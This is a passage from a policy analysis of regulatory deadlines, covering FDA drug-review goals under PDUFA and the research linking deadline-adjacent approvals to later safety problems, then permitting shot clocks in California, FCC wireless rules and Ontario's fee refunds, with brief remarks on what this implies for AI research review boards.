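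Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), under which drug companies pay fees that the FDA spends on reviewers, and the agency commits to review-time goals. If the FDA misses a goal, the company still has to wait, so PDUFA shows how a target date changes a review when missing it does not trigger approval. Researchers disagree about whether drugs approved close to the goal date are less safe.

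### The goals and the penalty for missing them

*Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) lists the early goals. By 1997 the FDA was to act on 90% of standard applications within twelve months and 90% of priority applications within six. Priority review is for drugs that would significantly improve on existing treatments or treat a condition with no satisfactory alternative. When Congress renewed the law in 1997, the standard goal fell in steps to ten months, which the FDA was to meet for 30% of applications by 1999 and 90% by 2002.

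Since the 2012 renewal, the clock for novel drugs has started after the sixty days in which the FDA decides whether an application is complete enough to review. The goals are now twelve months from the day the application arrives for standard review and eight months for priority review, according to Citeline's *User Fee Goal Dates*.

The FDA isn't fined for missing a goal, but the law expires every five years, and Congress could let the fees lapse if the agency did badly. In 2008 fees supplied about half of the $680 million the agency planned to spend on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist behind much of the research on these goals, thinks a single missed date mainly hurts the agency's reputation. He told Harvard Magazine, in *Prescription for Error?*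 (2008), that investors, financial analysts and patient groups all start to weigh in when a deadline comes up.

The FDA misses its goal for a drug whether it acts one day late or two years late. Once the date has passed, reviewers can no longer improve the agency's score by hurrying.

### Meeting a goal without approving the drug

The FDA meets a goal by acting on an application, whether or not it approves the drug. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 also counts complete responses, which are letters listing the faults that prevent approval, and applications withdrawn by the company. After a complete response, the company can fix the faults and resubmit, and the FDA has a new goal of two or six months, depending on how much there is to review.

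Today's reviewers could keep a drug off the market by doing nothing, whereas Frances Kelsey had to keep writing letters to block thalidomide. A complete response lets them keep a drug off the market and still meet the review-time goal.

The FDA met all ten of its review goals for applications from fiscal year 2024. The results for original applications were as follows.

| Type of application | Goal | Acted on in time |
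|---|---|---|
| Novel drugs and biological products, priority | 6 months from filing date | 38 of 40 |
| Novel drugs and biological products, standard | 10 months from filing date | 27 of 29, with 4 not yet due |
| Other new drug applications, priority | 6 months from receipt | 9 of 9 |
| Other new drug applications, standard | 10 months from receipt | 46 of 47 |

Preliminary figures show, however, that the agency approved 76% of that year's priority applications and 68% of the standard ones in the first round. It therefore met the first-round deadline without granting approval for roughly one in five priority applications and more than a quarter of the standard ones. For standard applications filed in fiscal year 2023, FDA reported a first-round approval rate of 56%.

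The Chamber of Commerce complains that the FDA sends too many complete response letters about drugs it later approves, often because of problems at a factory. The deadline itself may cause some of these letters. If a reviewer needs three more weeks to settle a question but the goal date is two weeks away, sending a letter protects the agency's record of meeting its goals and can delay the company by many months.

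The FDA can also gain time by refusing to file an application it considers too incomplete to review, and such applications don't count in the performance figures. If the company submits a major amendment, the agency can extend the goal by three months. A 95% success rate therefore means that the agency met the goal date, after any extensions, for 95% of the applications it accepted for review.

According to preliminary results, the FDA was meeting eight of its ten review goals for fiscal year 2025 at the end of September 2025. Each of the two shortfalls came from a single late application. The agency did less well on its goals for meetings and other procedures, achieving 25 of 32 for fiscal year 2024, possibly because fewer outsiders follow them. No review goal covers the monitoring of drugs already on sale, which the agency describes as a significant part of the work, so an office short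 of staff has good reason to put the work that has goals first.

Reviews are faster than they were in 1992. The Chamber puts the median approval time at twelve months for standard applications and eight for priority ones. It also says that about 70% of new medicines now reach the United States first, whereas in 1992 about 70% reached other countries first. The Chamber is a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the fees, and it compares an average for 1992 with medians for today. A few very long reviews can raise an average while barely changing the median, but that is unlikely to explain all of the fall from 29 months to twelve. Both medians match the review-time goals, which suggests that the FDA approves the typical drug at about the time it is due.

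### Approvals bunch before the date

The best-known study of these goals is *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, which Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They first examined when in the review the FDA approves drugs. Their data went back to 1950 and covered new molecular entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient the agency had not approved before.

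The analysis used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a drug still under review at the start of a month will be approved during that month. If forty applications are under review at the start of month ten and the FDA approves twenty of them that month, the hazard is 50%. A plain count of approvals would be misleading, since the FDA approves few drugs in month twenty partly because few are still under review by then.

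Harvard Magazine gives the results for 1993 to 2004. The FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a new drug during the last two months before the deadline as at other points in the review, and 2.7 times as likely as during the two months that followed it. The four decades before PDUFA showed no such pattern.

In a larger 2012 study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, adjusting for the size of the FDA's staff and differences among the fifty largest companies. For priority drugs under PDUFA, they estimated that the rate of approval among drugs still under review was eight times as high in month six as in month four, then fell nearly twelvefold by month eight. Much of this fall came after month seven, when approvals were still frequent.

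Standard drugs provide the more persuasive evidence, because their deadline moved. Approvals peaked in month twelve while the goal was twelve months, and in month ten after the goal became ten months. This shift is hard to explain except by the change in the goal. The drop after the ten-month deadline was less clear. The hazard of approval roughly halved in the following month, but chance could explain a difference of that size.

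Bunching near the deadline does not by itself prove haste, because most people finish close to a due date even when they have plenty of time. A reviewer might reach a view of a drug in month seven and then spend three months wording the label and inspecting the factory, in which case the deadline did no harm. A deadline can also slow an easy review if staff put the application aside for work that is due sooner. To tell whether reviewers were less careful, researchers have to look at what happened to the drugs after they went on sale.

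### Later safety problems

Among drugs approved since PDUFA began, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared those approved in the two months before a deadline with those approved at other times. They looked for three problems: withdrawal from the market for safety reasons, a new black-box warning (the most severe warning a drug label can carry), and the discontinuation of one or more dosage forms. Discontinuing a dosage form can be a first step in quietly taking a drug off the market, but a company may also drop a tablet size because it sells badly.

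In the original results, 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline later had a severe safety problem (a withdrawal or a black-box warning), compared with 3% of the other drugs.

One objection is that the FDA may leave its riskiest drugs until last, and that these would have caused more trouble however long the review took. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved just before a deadline were no more likely to be the first of their kind or to have gone before an outside advisory committee. They were also no more likely to treat diseases that often put people in hospital, which the researchers used as a sign of urgent demand. These checks weaken the objection, but none of them directly measures how many people later took each drug, which matters because doctors discover rare side effects sooner in a drug that millions of people use.

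If difficult drugs take longer to review and also turn out worse, those approved after a deadline should have the worst record. In a 2007 paper, which used data that were later corrected, Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline had a substantially different record from those approved after it and those approved very early. That is evidence against a simple link between difficulty and harm. But many of the late drugs had probably been through a complete response, after which the company supplied more data. Their better record may be due mostly to that data rather than to extra time for reviewers.

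### The FDA's rebuttal and the correction

The FDA immediately disputed the study. The agency could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Its deputy drug director, Douglas Throckmorton, said the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the goal date. His statement supports the finding that approvals bunch near the goal date, but suggests that the study put many drugs in the wrong group.

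The FDA also produced its own figures, which showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before a deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant, CTV News reported in *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Withdrawals are so rare that a real difference could easily fall short of statistical significance. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, pointed out that the agency can always refuse approval and said, "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready."

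Woodcock was right about the agency's powers, which are an important safeguard. A reviewer who runs out of time under PDUFA can keep the drug off the market by missing the goal date or sending a complete response letter. But the letter has to list faults, and a reviewer with a vague worry may not have found one yet. For a drug that seems good enough, approval is the easiest way to meet the goal.

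In July 2008, Carpenter published corrected figures and released the raw data. He admitted that the study had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said that the FDA's own records had missed many too.

| | Approved just before a deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Severe safety problems, original figures | 14% | 3% |
| Severe safety problems, corrected figures | 15% | 5% |
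| Number of drugs, corrected figures | 88 | 226 |

The correction reduced the ratio between the groups from nearly five to three. The percentages rest on very few drugs, about thirteen in the first group and eleven in the second. By a rough calculation from those counts, the odds of a severe problem were 3.4 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline, with a 95% range from about 1.5 to 8. The association is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Moving a handful of drugs from one group to the other would change the estimate a lot, so it mattered that the FDA and the researchers had different approval dates on file.

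### The 2012 follow-up

In 2012, Carpenter and colleagues studied the question again, using 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They adjusted for each drug's disease, priority status and application year, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, and the company's record of past approvals. The ranges below are based on their published standard errors.

| Later problem | Drugs in the analysis | Estimate for drugs approved just before a deadline | Approximate 95% range |
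|---|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 337 | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety | 337 | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 247 | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Dosage form discontinued | 337 | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The first three differences are larger than chance would easily explain, but the fourth is not, so the finding about dosage forms did not hold for new drugs as a whole. The estimate for withdrawals is the largest and by far the least precise.

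The researchers also used matching, in case the FDA decides on riskier drugs late. They compared each drug approved just before a deadline with similar drugs approved at other times, and dropped those without a good match. The results varied somewhat with the method, but drugs approved just before a deadline were not significantly safer in any of the checks. Matching can only account for recorded differences, and the researchers accepted that an unrecorded one might still explain the result.

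Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the damage happens at the end of a review, when staff settle the label and seek outside advice. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to debate applications and that labels were finished in a rush. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under PDUFA were less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs reviewed earlier. It is less certain that this was especially true of drugs approved close to a deadline, because only one of their two models showed a significant difference. If rushed labels are the problem, some of the harm comes from poor warnings about drugs that the FDA was right to approve.

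The researchers left out every drug that the FDA refused, because they had no consistent data on refusals and thought that reviewers face different incentives when they refuse a drug. The study therefore cannot show whether deadlines also led the FDA to turn down good drugs.

The painkiller Vioxx was among the drugs that the FDA approved close to a deadline. Its maker withdrew the drug in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. We can't conclude from a single case that two more months of review would have caught the danger, which might have appeared only after many patients had taken the drug for a long time.

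### What faster review was worth

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson and colleagues (2008) compared the benefits and harms of PDUFA as a whole. They estimated that getting drugs onto the market sooner was worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated an extreme upper limit of about 56,000 years of life lost because of drugs that were submitted under the first two versions of PDUFA and later withdrawn for safety reasons.

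On those figures, the benefit was at least two and a half times the harm, but the two estimates are not equally reliable. The estimate of life-years gained divides an economic value by $100,000 per year of life, so it depends on how well drug sales reflect health benefits. The estimate of harm counts only withdrawn drugs, leaving out injuries from drugs that stayed on sale with a stronger warning. But it probably overstates the harm PDUFA caused through the withdrawn drugs, since the FDA would have approved some of them anyway.

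Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Industry Funding of the FDA*, compared drugs approved before and after 1992. Approval times fell by more than the earlier trend predicted, and the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety did not change significantly. Frank and colleagues (2014) followed drugs for up to sixteen years and also counted new black-box warnings. They found 26.7 withdrawals or new warnings per hundred drugs approved after PDUFA, against 21.2 per hundred before it. Some of the rise may reflect better detection of side effects or a greater readiness to issue warnings, so it is weak evidence of worse reviews.

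These findings are compatible with Carpenter's results. Extra reviewers could have improved most reviews while the deadlines made some worse, leaving the overall withdrawal rate about the same. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledged that the deadlines may have done more good than harm. Earlier approval helps every patient who needs the drug, and even among drugs approved just before a deadline, 85% had no severe safety problem, according to the corrected 2008 figures.

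### Staff or deadlines

PDUFA introduced funding and deadlines together, so comparing review times before and after 1992 can't show which one made the FDA faster. The models from 2012 suggest that staffing mattered a lot. Each extra employee at the FDA's drug centre was associated with a rise of about 0.1% in the monthly hazard of approval. The centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and compounding 0.1% over those 1,354 added employees gives nearly a fourfold increase in the hazard. The published estimate is rounded, so the true multiple could be anywhere from two to almost eight. In the same models, the hazard fell by 3.5% or more with each later year of application, which offset part of the gain.

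But extra staff cannot explain why approvals bunched in month twelve under one goal and in month ten under the next, because the centre employs the same number of people whether a given drug is in its tenth month of review or its eleventh. Extra staff also don't easily explain the safety results, which compare drugs that the FDA approved in the same years with similar resources. Most likely, the fees did much to shorten reviews and the deadlines determined when they ended.

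Thousands of employees left the FDA in 2025, yet reviewers met nearly all their goals for the 53 novel drugs and biological products the agency approved that year, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. Only two of those reviews took longer than twelve months after the FDA accepted the application, and in both cases the agency had extended the review to study new data. So the deadlines can keep reviews on schedule through at least one year of heavy staff losses. It will take years to learn whether the reviews were as careful, since a black-box warning or a withdrawal can come long after approval. The analysis also covered only approved drugs, so it does not show whether overstretched reviewers sent more complete response letters.

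More recent research suggests that reviewers may hurry even without a legal deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals in several countries surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges later had more reports of serious side effects, including deaths. Cohen, Gurun and Li attribute the pattern to "desk-clearing", in which officials try to finish a certain amount of work before a natural break. This strengthens the case that rushed approvals are less safe. It also means that abolishing PDUFA's goals would not get rid of the problem, because reviewers would still rush to finish work before these breaks.

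Carpenter preferred funding more staff and relying less on deadlines. He and the doctoral student Justin Grimmer built a mathematical model of an agency that is penalized for lateness, in which doubling the penalty can increase error fourfold or more. The result is theoretical, and the drug data do not test it directly, but it bears on proposals that go further than PDUFA. When an FDA reviewer misses a goal, the agency's reputation suffers and the drug stays off the market. Under a default-to-proceed deadline, a reviewer who misses the date loses the chance to stop the project before it starts, which is a much heavier penalty. An AI review board with such a deadline and too few staff should therefore expect its reviews to be at least as rushed near the deadline as the FDA's have been.

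### The renewal due in 2027

The FDA's authority to collect the fees expires in September 2027, and Congress must still pass a law to renew it. The agency opened the renewal process with a public meeting in July 2025 and was negotiating with the industry by that November (FDA, *PDUFA VIII*). It released the proposed commitments for fiscal years 2028 to 2032 on 13 August 2026 (Eglovitch 2026, *PDUFA VIII*) and took public comments until mid-October. In November a senior FDA official said that the midterm elections were unlikely to affect the renewal (RAPS, *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*).

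The proposal keeps the existing timelines for reviewing applications, according to BIO's *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026), a summary from the biotechnology industry's trade group. However, if inspectors find faults at a factory, the FDA could extend the goal date once, by three months, after meeting the company to discuss the repairs. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) explains that the aim is to settle such faults within the first round of review. At present the FDA may have to send a complete response, after which the company has to resubmit and the agency can take up to six more months. The limit of one extension per application would stop the FDA from using it to delay indefinitely.

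The fees would also change in ways unrelated to review speed. A company would pay half the usual application fee if its data included an early US-based trial begun after 1 October 2027.

The FDA would hire an outside assessor to examine first-round reviews, starting in fiscal year 2028. To help reduce avoidable refusals and missed deadlines, the assessor would study the reasons for approvals and complete responses and how often the FDA extends its review deadlines. As Arnold & Porter describe it, the assessment would not cover the safety of drugs after approval, so it would not settle the dispute that began in 2008.

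## Permitting shot clocks from 1977 to 2026

If the FDA misses its goal for reviewing a new drug, the company keeps waiting. Legislators and regulators have set harsher consequences for late decisions on building and antenna permits, including automatic approval, lawsuits and refunds of application fees. These penalties often did less than their supporters hoped, largely because local officials could control when the clock started.

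| Rule | Time allowed | What follows a missed date |
|---|---|---|
| California, housing projects | 60 or 90 days after environmental review | Deemed approval |
| Federal rule of 2009, wireless sites | 90 or 150 days | The applicant may sue |
| Federal rule of 2014, changes to existing wireless sites | 60 days | Deemed approval, once the applicant gives written notice |
| Federal rule of 2018, small antennas | 60 or 90 days | The applicant may sue, with a stronger case |
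| Ontario, zoning changes, 2023 to 2024 | 90, 150 and 210 days | The municipality refunds half, three quarters and then all of the fee |

### California's automatic approval

California passed the Permit Streamlining Act in 1977 to speed up local decisions on building projects. Bronowski (1991), in *Is Permit Streamlining Act a New Protection Or a False Hope?*, describes how it worked at the time. A city had thirty days to tell a developer whether an application was complete and, if not, what was missing. Once the application was complete, the city had a year to decide on a project that needed a full environmental impact report, or six months if the project needed only a negative declaration, a shorter document finding no significant effect on the environment. If the city missed the deadline, the law treated the project as approved, as long as the public had received notice.

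A separate law, the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), requires the environmental study. The two laws conflict when a city reaches the approval deadline with the study unfinished. In *Land Waste Management v. Contra Costa County* (1990), a state appeals court resolved the conflict by making the approval clock wait for the study. Elmendorf and Duncheon (2022), in *When Super-Statutes Collide*, argue that the legislature probably meant the two clocks to run at the same time. Still, there is a good reason for the court's rule, because the study protects neighbours and the wider public, and without the rule a city could deprive them of that protection by doing nothing.

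But a city can put off the approval deadline by not finishing the environmental study. CEQA has a separate one-year limit for an environmental impact report, but the project isn't automatically approved if the city misses it. A developer can ask a judge to make the city decide whether to accept a finished report, but the judge can't order the city to accept it.

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors took advantage of this in October 2021, when it considered a plan for nearly 500 homes on a downtown parking lot. The planning commission had found that the project met every applicable requirement, and state housing law makes it hard to refuse such a project. The supervisors voted to require more environmental study instead of refusing the project. Elmendorf and Duncheon found no published opinion in fifty years of CEQA that settled whether a developer can challenge a demand for unnecessary study,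 but a project's opponents can easily sue over too little study. A city that asks for another report therefore runs almost no legal risk, which gives officials a reason to delay, much as fear of blame does for drug reviewers.

Los Angeles had its first automatic approval in 1990, thirteen years after the Act passed. A developer wanted to build shops on Venice's Ocean Front Walk. The city accepted the first applications as complete in October 1988, then took sixteen months to produce an initial environmental study. The City Attorney concluded that the project was approved by law, and in July 1990 a zoning official granted all six permits without conditions. Local opponents appealed, and the state Attorney General's office joined them, arguing that the Act was never meant to override CEQA. The city's zoning appeals board sent the project back for ordinary review. Los Angeles then stopped accepting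 applications from developers without environmental clearance, so the clock could not start until the environmental study was finished.

The Venice permits also show a drawback of deemed approval that applies even when a project is safe. When a permit is issued by default, the city loses the chance to set conditions, such as requiring the developer to add parking or limit noise.

Until 2025 the public notice requirement was another obstacle to automatic approval. The older text of the law, which Sierra County reproduces in its code, allowed deemed approval "only if the public notice required by law has occurred". The city normally sends that notice, so a city could prevent approval by doing nothing. A developer could send the notice instead, after giving the city seven days' warning. In *Mahon v. County of San Mateo* (2006), the county did send a notice, but the California Court of Appeal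 rejected a landowner's claim to automatic approval because the notice was not the kind the Act required.

Cox Castle's *Reducing Red Tape* (2025), a guide from a law firm that represents developers, says the do-it-yourself notice was cumbersome and "rarely used". Nobody appears to keep a statewide count of deemed approvals, so the evidence on how often developers get them is lawyers' impressions and a few court cases.

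### What San Francisco's records show

O'Neill, Adury and colleagues (2024) provide the best measurements in *Examining Local Law, Policy, and Planning Practice on Development in San Francisco*. They compiled records of 284 approvals the city granted between 2014 and 2021 for projects with at least five homes, and interviewed planners and developers.

The city usually missed the Act's first deadline, which gave it thirty days to tell a developer whether an application was complete. The researchers could find both the application date and the date of the city's answer for 72 projects, and the city answered late on 56 of them (78%). It improved somewhat over time, missing the deadline in all 19 cases filed before 2018 and in 37 of the 53 filed later. The records were missing for almost half of the projects examined, and the city may have done better or worse on those.

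When a city misses this deadline, the law treats the application as complete. This did little to help San Francisco developers, because the clock for the final decision could not start until environmental review ended. O'Neill and colleagues could date the end of that review for 95 projects. In at least 48 of them, the review ended within sixty days of the final approval. The approval clock therefore covered only the last few weeks of a process that typically took more than two years, and the researchers conclude that the Act had little effect on the total time.

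The study attributes the late environmental decisions mainly to local politics. Under city rules, opponents can appeal an environmental decision to the Board of Supervisors after the project's final approval, and nearly all the planners interviewed feared the board more than a lawsuit. Preparing for one appeal took 374 hours of staff time and cost $52,204, although the opponents later withdrew it. Planners who expect such an appeal have good reason to keep a file open until they have answered every likely complaint.

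The median time to a discretionary approval, one in which officials may use their own judgment, rose from 27 months in 2014–2017 to 34 months in 2018–2021, with the Permit Streamlining Act in force throughout.

A state law, SB 35, made approval much faster for qualifying projects, most of them affordable housing. It required officials to approve a project without environmental review if it met fixed written standards. The median time for the nine projects that used only this route was 3.4 months, and the longest took under eight. The median was 24 months for thirteen projects that complied with the zoning rules and needed only a discretionary building permit.

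The comparison exaggerates the effect of SB 35, because the city already expedited affordable housing. Still, fully affordable projects on the discretionary route took about 20 months, compared with less than three for those that used only SB 35. These groups are tiny and the dataset contains no refusals, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. SB 35 set deadlines and also removed most of what officials could dispute, so the deadlines can't be the only cause of the gap.

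### The 2025 amendment

On 30 June 2025 California removed the notice condition. Under the current wording in Public.Law's *Government Code section 65956*, a city's failure to decide in time "shall be deemed approval". The city must still give notice and hold any hearing the law requires, and a developer can ask a court to make it do so.

The legislature also set short deadlines for projects over which officials have little discretion. A city has sixty days to decide on a housing project that it must approve if the plans meet written standards. For housing in built-up areas that qualifies for a new CEQA exemption, it has thirty days after consultation with Native American tribes ends. Neither deadline depends on completing an environmental study. For other projects, Cox Castle still describes deemed approval as "somewhat elusive", because most cities finish the environmental review on the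 day they decide.

An early dispute concerns Project Vela, a 23-storey tower planned for the Pacific Beach neighbourhood of San Diego. In late 2025 the developer, Kalonymus, argued that the city had missed a state deadline and must issue building permits at once, according to the Times of San Diego. The city replied that its staff had asked for several rounds of corrections because the plans were incomplete or incorrect, and that the developer had changed the design with every submission. In December it told Kalonymus that it could not approve the tower as proposed. The two sides were at an impasse in February, nearly two years after the first application (van Grove, 2026, *City and Developer of Pacific Beach ‘Tower’ Clash Over Legality of Project*). Removing the notice condition has not ended arguments about whether an application was complete enough to start the clock.

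A deemed approval may not be final either. Huckelbridge explains in the memo *AB 130 and Coastal Commission Appeals When Projects Are Deemed Approved* that the amendment did not change the process for appealing a local permit to the state's Coastal Commission. Neighbours may also go to court. In 2025, opponents of a building plan in Santa Barbara asked the Superior Court there to rule that no project can be deemed approved without the public notice that the constitution requires. Other neighbours are likely to try the same argument now that the Act itself has no notice condition.

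### Wireless sites and the right to sue

The federal clock for wireless equipment began with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which requires local governments to decide on requests to install such equipment "within a reasonable period of time" but does not define that period. At first, a company's only remedy if a government failed to act was to sue within thirty days. By 2009, according to industry figures, about 760 of some 3,300 pending applications were more than a year old.

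In 2009, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) defined a reasonable period for local governments to decide on wireless antenna applications as 90 days for adding an antenna to an existing structure and 150 days for other sites. If a local government took longer, a court would presume that it had failed to act, but the government could still show that it had needed the time. The wireless industry had asked the FCC to treat applications as approved once the deadline passed. The FCC refused because Congress had left it to judges to choose a remedy for each case.

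Two Texas cities, Arlington and San Antonio, argued that the FCC had no authority to set the clocks. At the time, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, but the cities said courts should not defer on the extent of the agency's own power. The Supreme Court ruled against them 6–3 in *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013). Justice Scalia wrote that there is no separate class of questions about an agency's power, because the issue in every such case is whether the agency stayed within the limits of its statute. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, writing that judges must first decide for themselves whether Congress gave the agency authority over the matter. A lower court had already upheld the 90- and 150-day limits, and the Supreme Court did not consider whether they were sensible.

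The Supreme Court abandoned this kind of deference in 2024. Judges who review any new FCC clock will decide for themselves what the statute allows, so it is riskier for the agency to add deemed approval to a law that provides only for lawsuits.

### Deemed approval for changes to existing sites

Congress went further in 2012 for small changes to existing towers and antenna sites. Under Section 6409(a) of the Spectrum Act, a local government "may not deny, and shall approve" a change that does not substantially alter the size of the structure. The FCC's 2014 order gave local governments sixty days to decide on such changes, down from ninety, as RCR Wireless reported. If they miss the deadline, the application counts as granted once the company notifies the local government in writing that time has run out.

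Montgomery County, Maryland, and other local governments challenged the order under the constitutional rule that the federal government may not compel states to carry out a federal programme. In *Montgomery County v. FCC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the order did not compel them to do anything, because an application would take effect even if local officials ignored it. Deemed approval thus helped the order survive, since the constitutional objection would have been stronger if the FCC had ordered officials to sign permits.

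The sixty-day rule applies only to changes within measurable limits. Raising a tall tower by more than 10%, for example, generally disqualifies a project. Congress had already decided that changes within the limits deserve approval, so a local official only has to check that the project qualifies. If the official never checks, the likely harm is small.

The harm from a deemed approval of a wireless permit is also mostly reversible, because the company can move a badly placed antenna at some expense. Nobody can recall a dangerous research method after publication, or the weights of an AI model after strangers have copied them. Wireless permits are therefore a fair guide to how officials respond to a deadline, but a poor guide to how much harm a default-to-proceed rule could do in research.

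### Small antennas and the proposals of 2025 and 2026

In 2018 the FCC set new clocks for small cells, compact antennas that companies often fix to lamp posts and utility poles. Local governments have 60 days to decide on an application to use an existing structure and 90 days for a new one. The agency again stopped short of deemed approval, but it strengthened companies' position in court by presuming that a missed deadline was an unlawful ban on service. It also said it expected judges to order permits quickly in most cases.

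Both sides challenged the order in *City of Portland v. United States* (2020). Cities argued that the clocks were too short, and wireless companies argued that the FCC should have adopted deemed approval. A federal appeals court rejected both arguments. The clocks were only presumptions, so a city with a good reason for taking longer could still justify the delay in court. The 2012 law orders local governments to approve certain changes, while the 1996 law only requires a decision within a reasonable time, so the FCC could reasonably treat a missed deadline differently under the two laws. The court also upheld the FCC's limits on local fees but struck down parts of its restrictions on local rules about how antennas look.

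FCC's *Build America* (2025) reopened the question by inviting comments on further limits to local control. According to PolicyRisk's *FCC Proposes Faster Path for 5G Towers, Less Bureaucratic Snags*, the agency asked, among other things, whether to adopt deemed approval when a shot clock is missed instead of relying on the courts. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a think tank, urged the agency to extend the small-cell clocks and fee caps to large towers. Local governments asked for fifteen more days to reply to the comments. The FCC refused in January 2026, saying one federal holiday did not justify an extension.

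According to the consultancy JSI, the agency has since proposed a 120-day clock for permits to lay cables and other wired infrastructure, and replies to comments are due on 5 November 2026.

The evidence that these clocks speed up construction consists of national totals and anecdotes. In a statement on the 2025 proposal, the FCC said its 2018 reforms "worked", noting that the number of cell sites in service had more than doubled since then. But wireless companies were building their 5G networks in those years and would have added many sites anyway. The reforms also capped fees and exempted small cells from some federal reviews, although a court struck down much of that exemption in 2019. A better test would compare approval times for tower changes just inside the size limits of the sixty-day rule with those for changes just outside them.

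### Ontario's refunds

In April 2022, Ontario enacted Bill 109, which penalized municipalities financially for late decisions. BradfordToday's *Bill 109 causes concern for council* reported that a municipality that was late with a decision on a zoning change had to refund 50% of the application fee, then 75% and finally all of it. These refunds were due 90, 150 and 210 days after a complete application. Plans for the layout of individual sites had shorter limits. The applicant still had to wait for permission. After a postponement of several months, the refunds applied to applications made from 1 July 2023.

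Municipalities responded by moving much of the review to a stage before the official application, when no clock was running. *Responding to Bill 109*, by the planning consultancy Urban Strategies, describes a "newfound urgency" to do this across the province. According to the Ontario Bar Association, many municipalities made consultation before filing compulsory. A developer might therefore spend months answering questions and commissioning studies before the municipality would accept the application, and the decision could still officially be on time.

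Toronto did this too, but it also added staff. City councillor Jaye Robinson's summary, *Provincial Bill 109, More Homes for Everyone Act*, lists 150 new positions alongside compulsory consultation and a policy of reviewing applications only once they were complete. Refunds threatened the fee income that paid for such staff. A 2023 City of Toronto report warned that the risk to cost recovery would continue into 2024. Taking fees away from an office that is late because it has too few planners is likely to increase its delays.

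The schedule also shared a weakness with the FDA's review goals. Once a municipality passed day 210, it had lost the whole fee and had no financial reason to hurry.

The province introduced a bill to repeal the refunds on 10 April 2024, just over nine months after they took effect, and it became law on 6 June. The Ontario Ministry of Municipal Affairs and Housing's *Proposed Planning Act, City of Toronto Act, 2006, and Municipal Act, 2001* (2024) states that removing the refunds would "speed up local decisions", the same reason the government had given for introducing them. AMO's *Bill 185, Cutting Red Tape to* (2024), a submission from the association of Ontario's municipalities, reports that many developers as well as municipalities wanted the refunds repealed. Developers probably cared far more about getting permission than about recovering a fee.

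No before-and-after measurement shows whether the refunds made approvals faster or slower. The Ontario Bar Association's *Will It Be Enough* calls the refunds' effect "a point of controversy". A study that measured time only from the official application would be misleading, because review time might have moved to the stage before the application.

### How permit offices adapt

Officials can avoid a deadline by sending back an application as incomplete, a tactic California has gradually limited. The California Department of Housing and Community Development's *Portions of the Permit Streamlining Act* (2026) sets out the current rules. A city must publish a checklist of what it needs, and it may call an application incomplete only if something on the list is missing. When the developer resubmits, the city can't ask for anything new. If the developer appeals and hears nothing for sixty days,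 the law treats the application as complete. In 2023 the department reminded Berkeley that the thirty-day deadline counts days when City Hall is closed.

These limits would have stopped the FDA from restarting the clock on thalidomide as Frances Kelsey did, because her questions about nerve damage came from a report that appeared after the company had filed. A fixed checklist works well for apartment buildings because planners have seen thousands of them. But reviewers of new research sometimes cannot know what to ask next until they have an answer to their first question.

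Ontario's early consultations had a precedent in San Francisco, which until 2023 required developers of many larger projects to obtain a preliminary assessment before applying. O'Neill and colleagues found that the median gap between the two filings was five months and the mean nearly twelve, so a few projects must have waited for years. Developers may have taken some of that time themselves. Early talks can also be useful, as the FDA hopes they will be in its pilot for drug trials, provided that the applicant can end them by filing. Under the FCC's 2018 order, the clock starts when a company submits its application, even if the city refuses to accept it before a preliminary review. When Ontario repealed the refunds, it made early consultation voluntary and let applicants go to a tribunal at any time to challenge a municipality's demands for more documents. Offices may still refuse to accept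 applications at intake. In comments to the FCC, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked it to clearly ban "permit intake rejections" for wireless projects.

An agency can also get around a deadline by asking the applicant to agree to a later one. Clarington, a municipality east of Toronto, created a waiver of the refund for cases where staff and the applicant were working together in good faith, the Durham Post reported. Niagara Now's *Waiver aims to protect town from development fee refunds* describes a similar form that a town in the Niagara region drew up so that staff could continue past the deadline. Such agreements make sense when both sides need more time, but a developer may find it hard to refuse a request from the office that will decide on the project, and perhaps on the next one too. A developer who keeps cooperating after a deadline can also lose the right to enforce it. In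 *Schellinger Brothers v. City of Sebastopol* (2009), a California appeals court held that a developer had lost that right by working with the city long after CEQA's one-year limit had passed.

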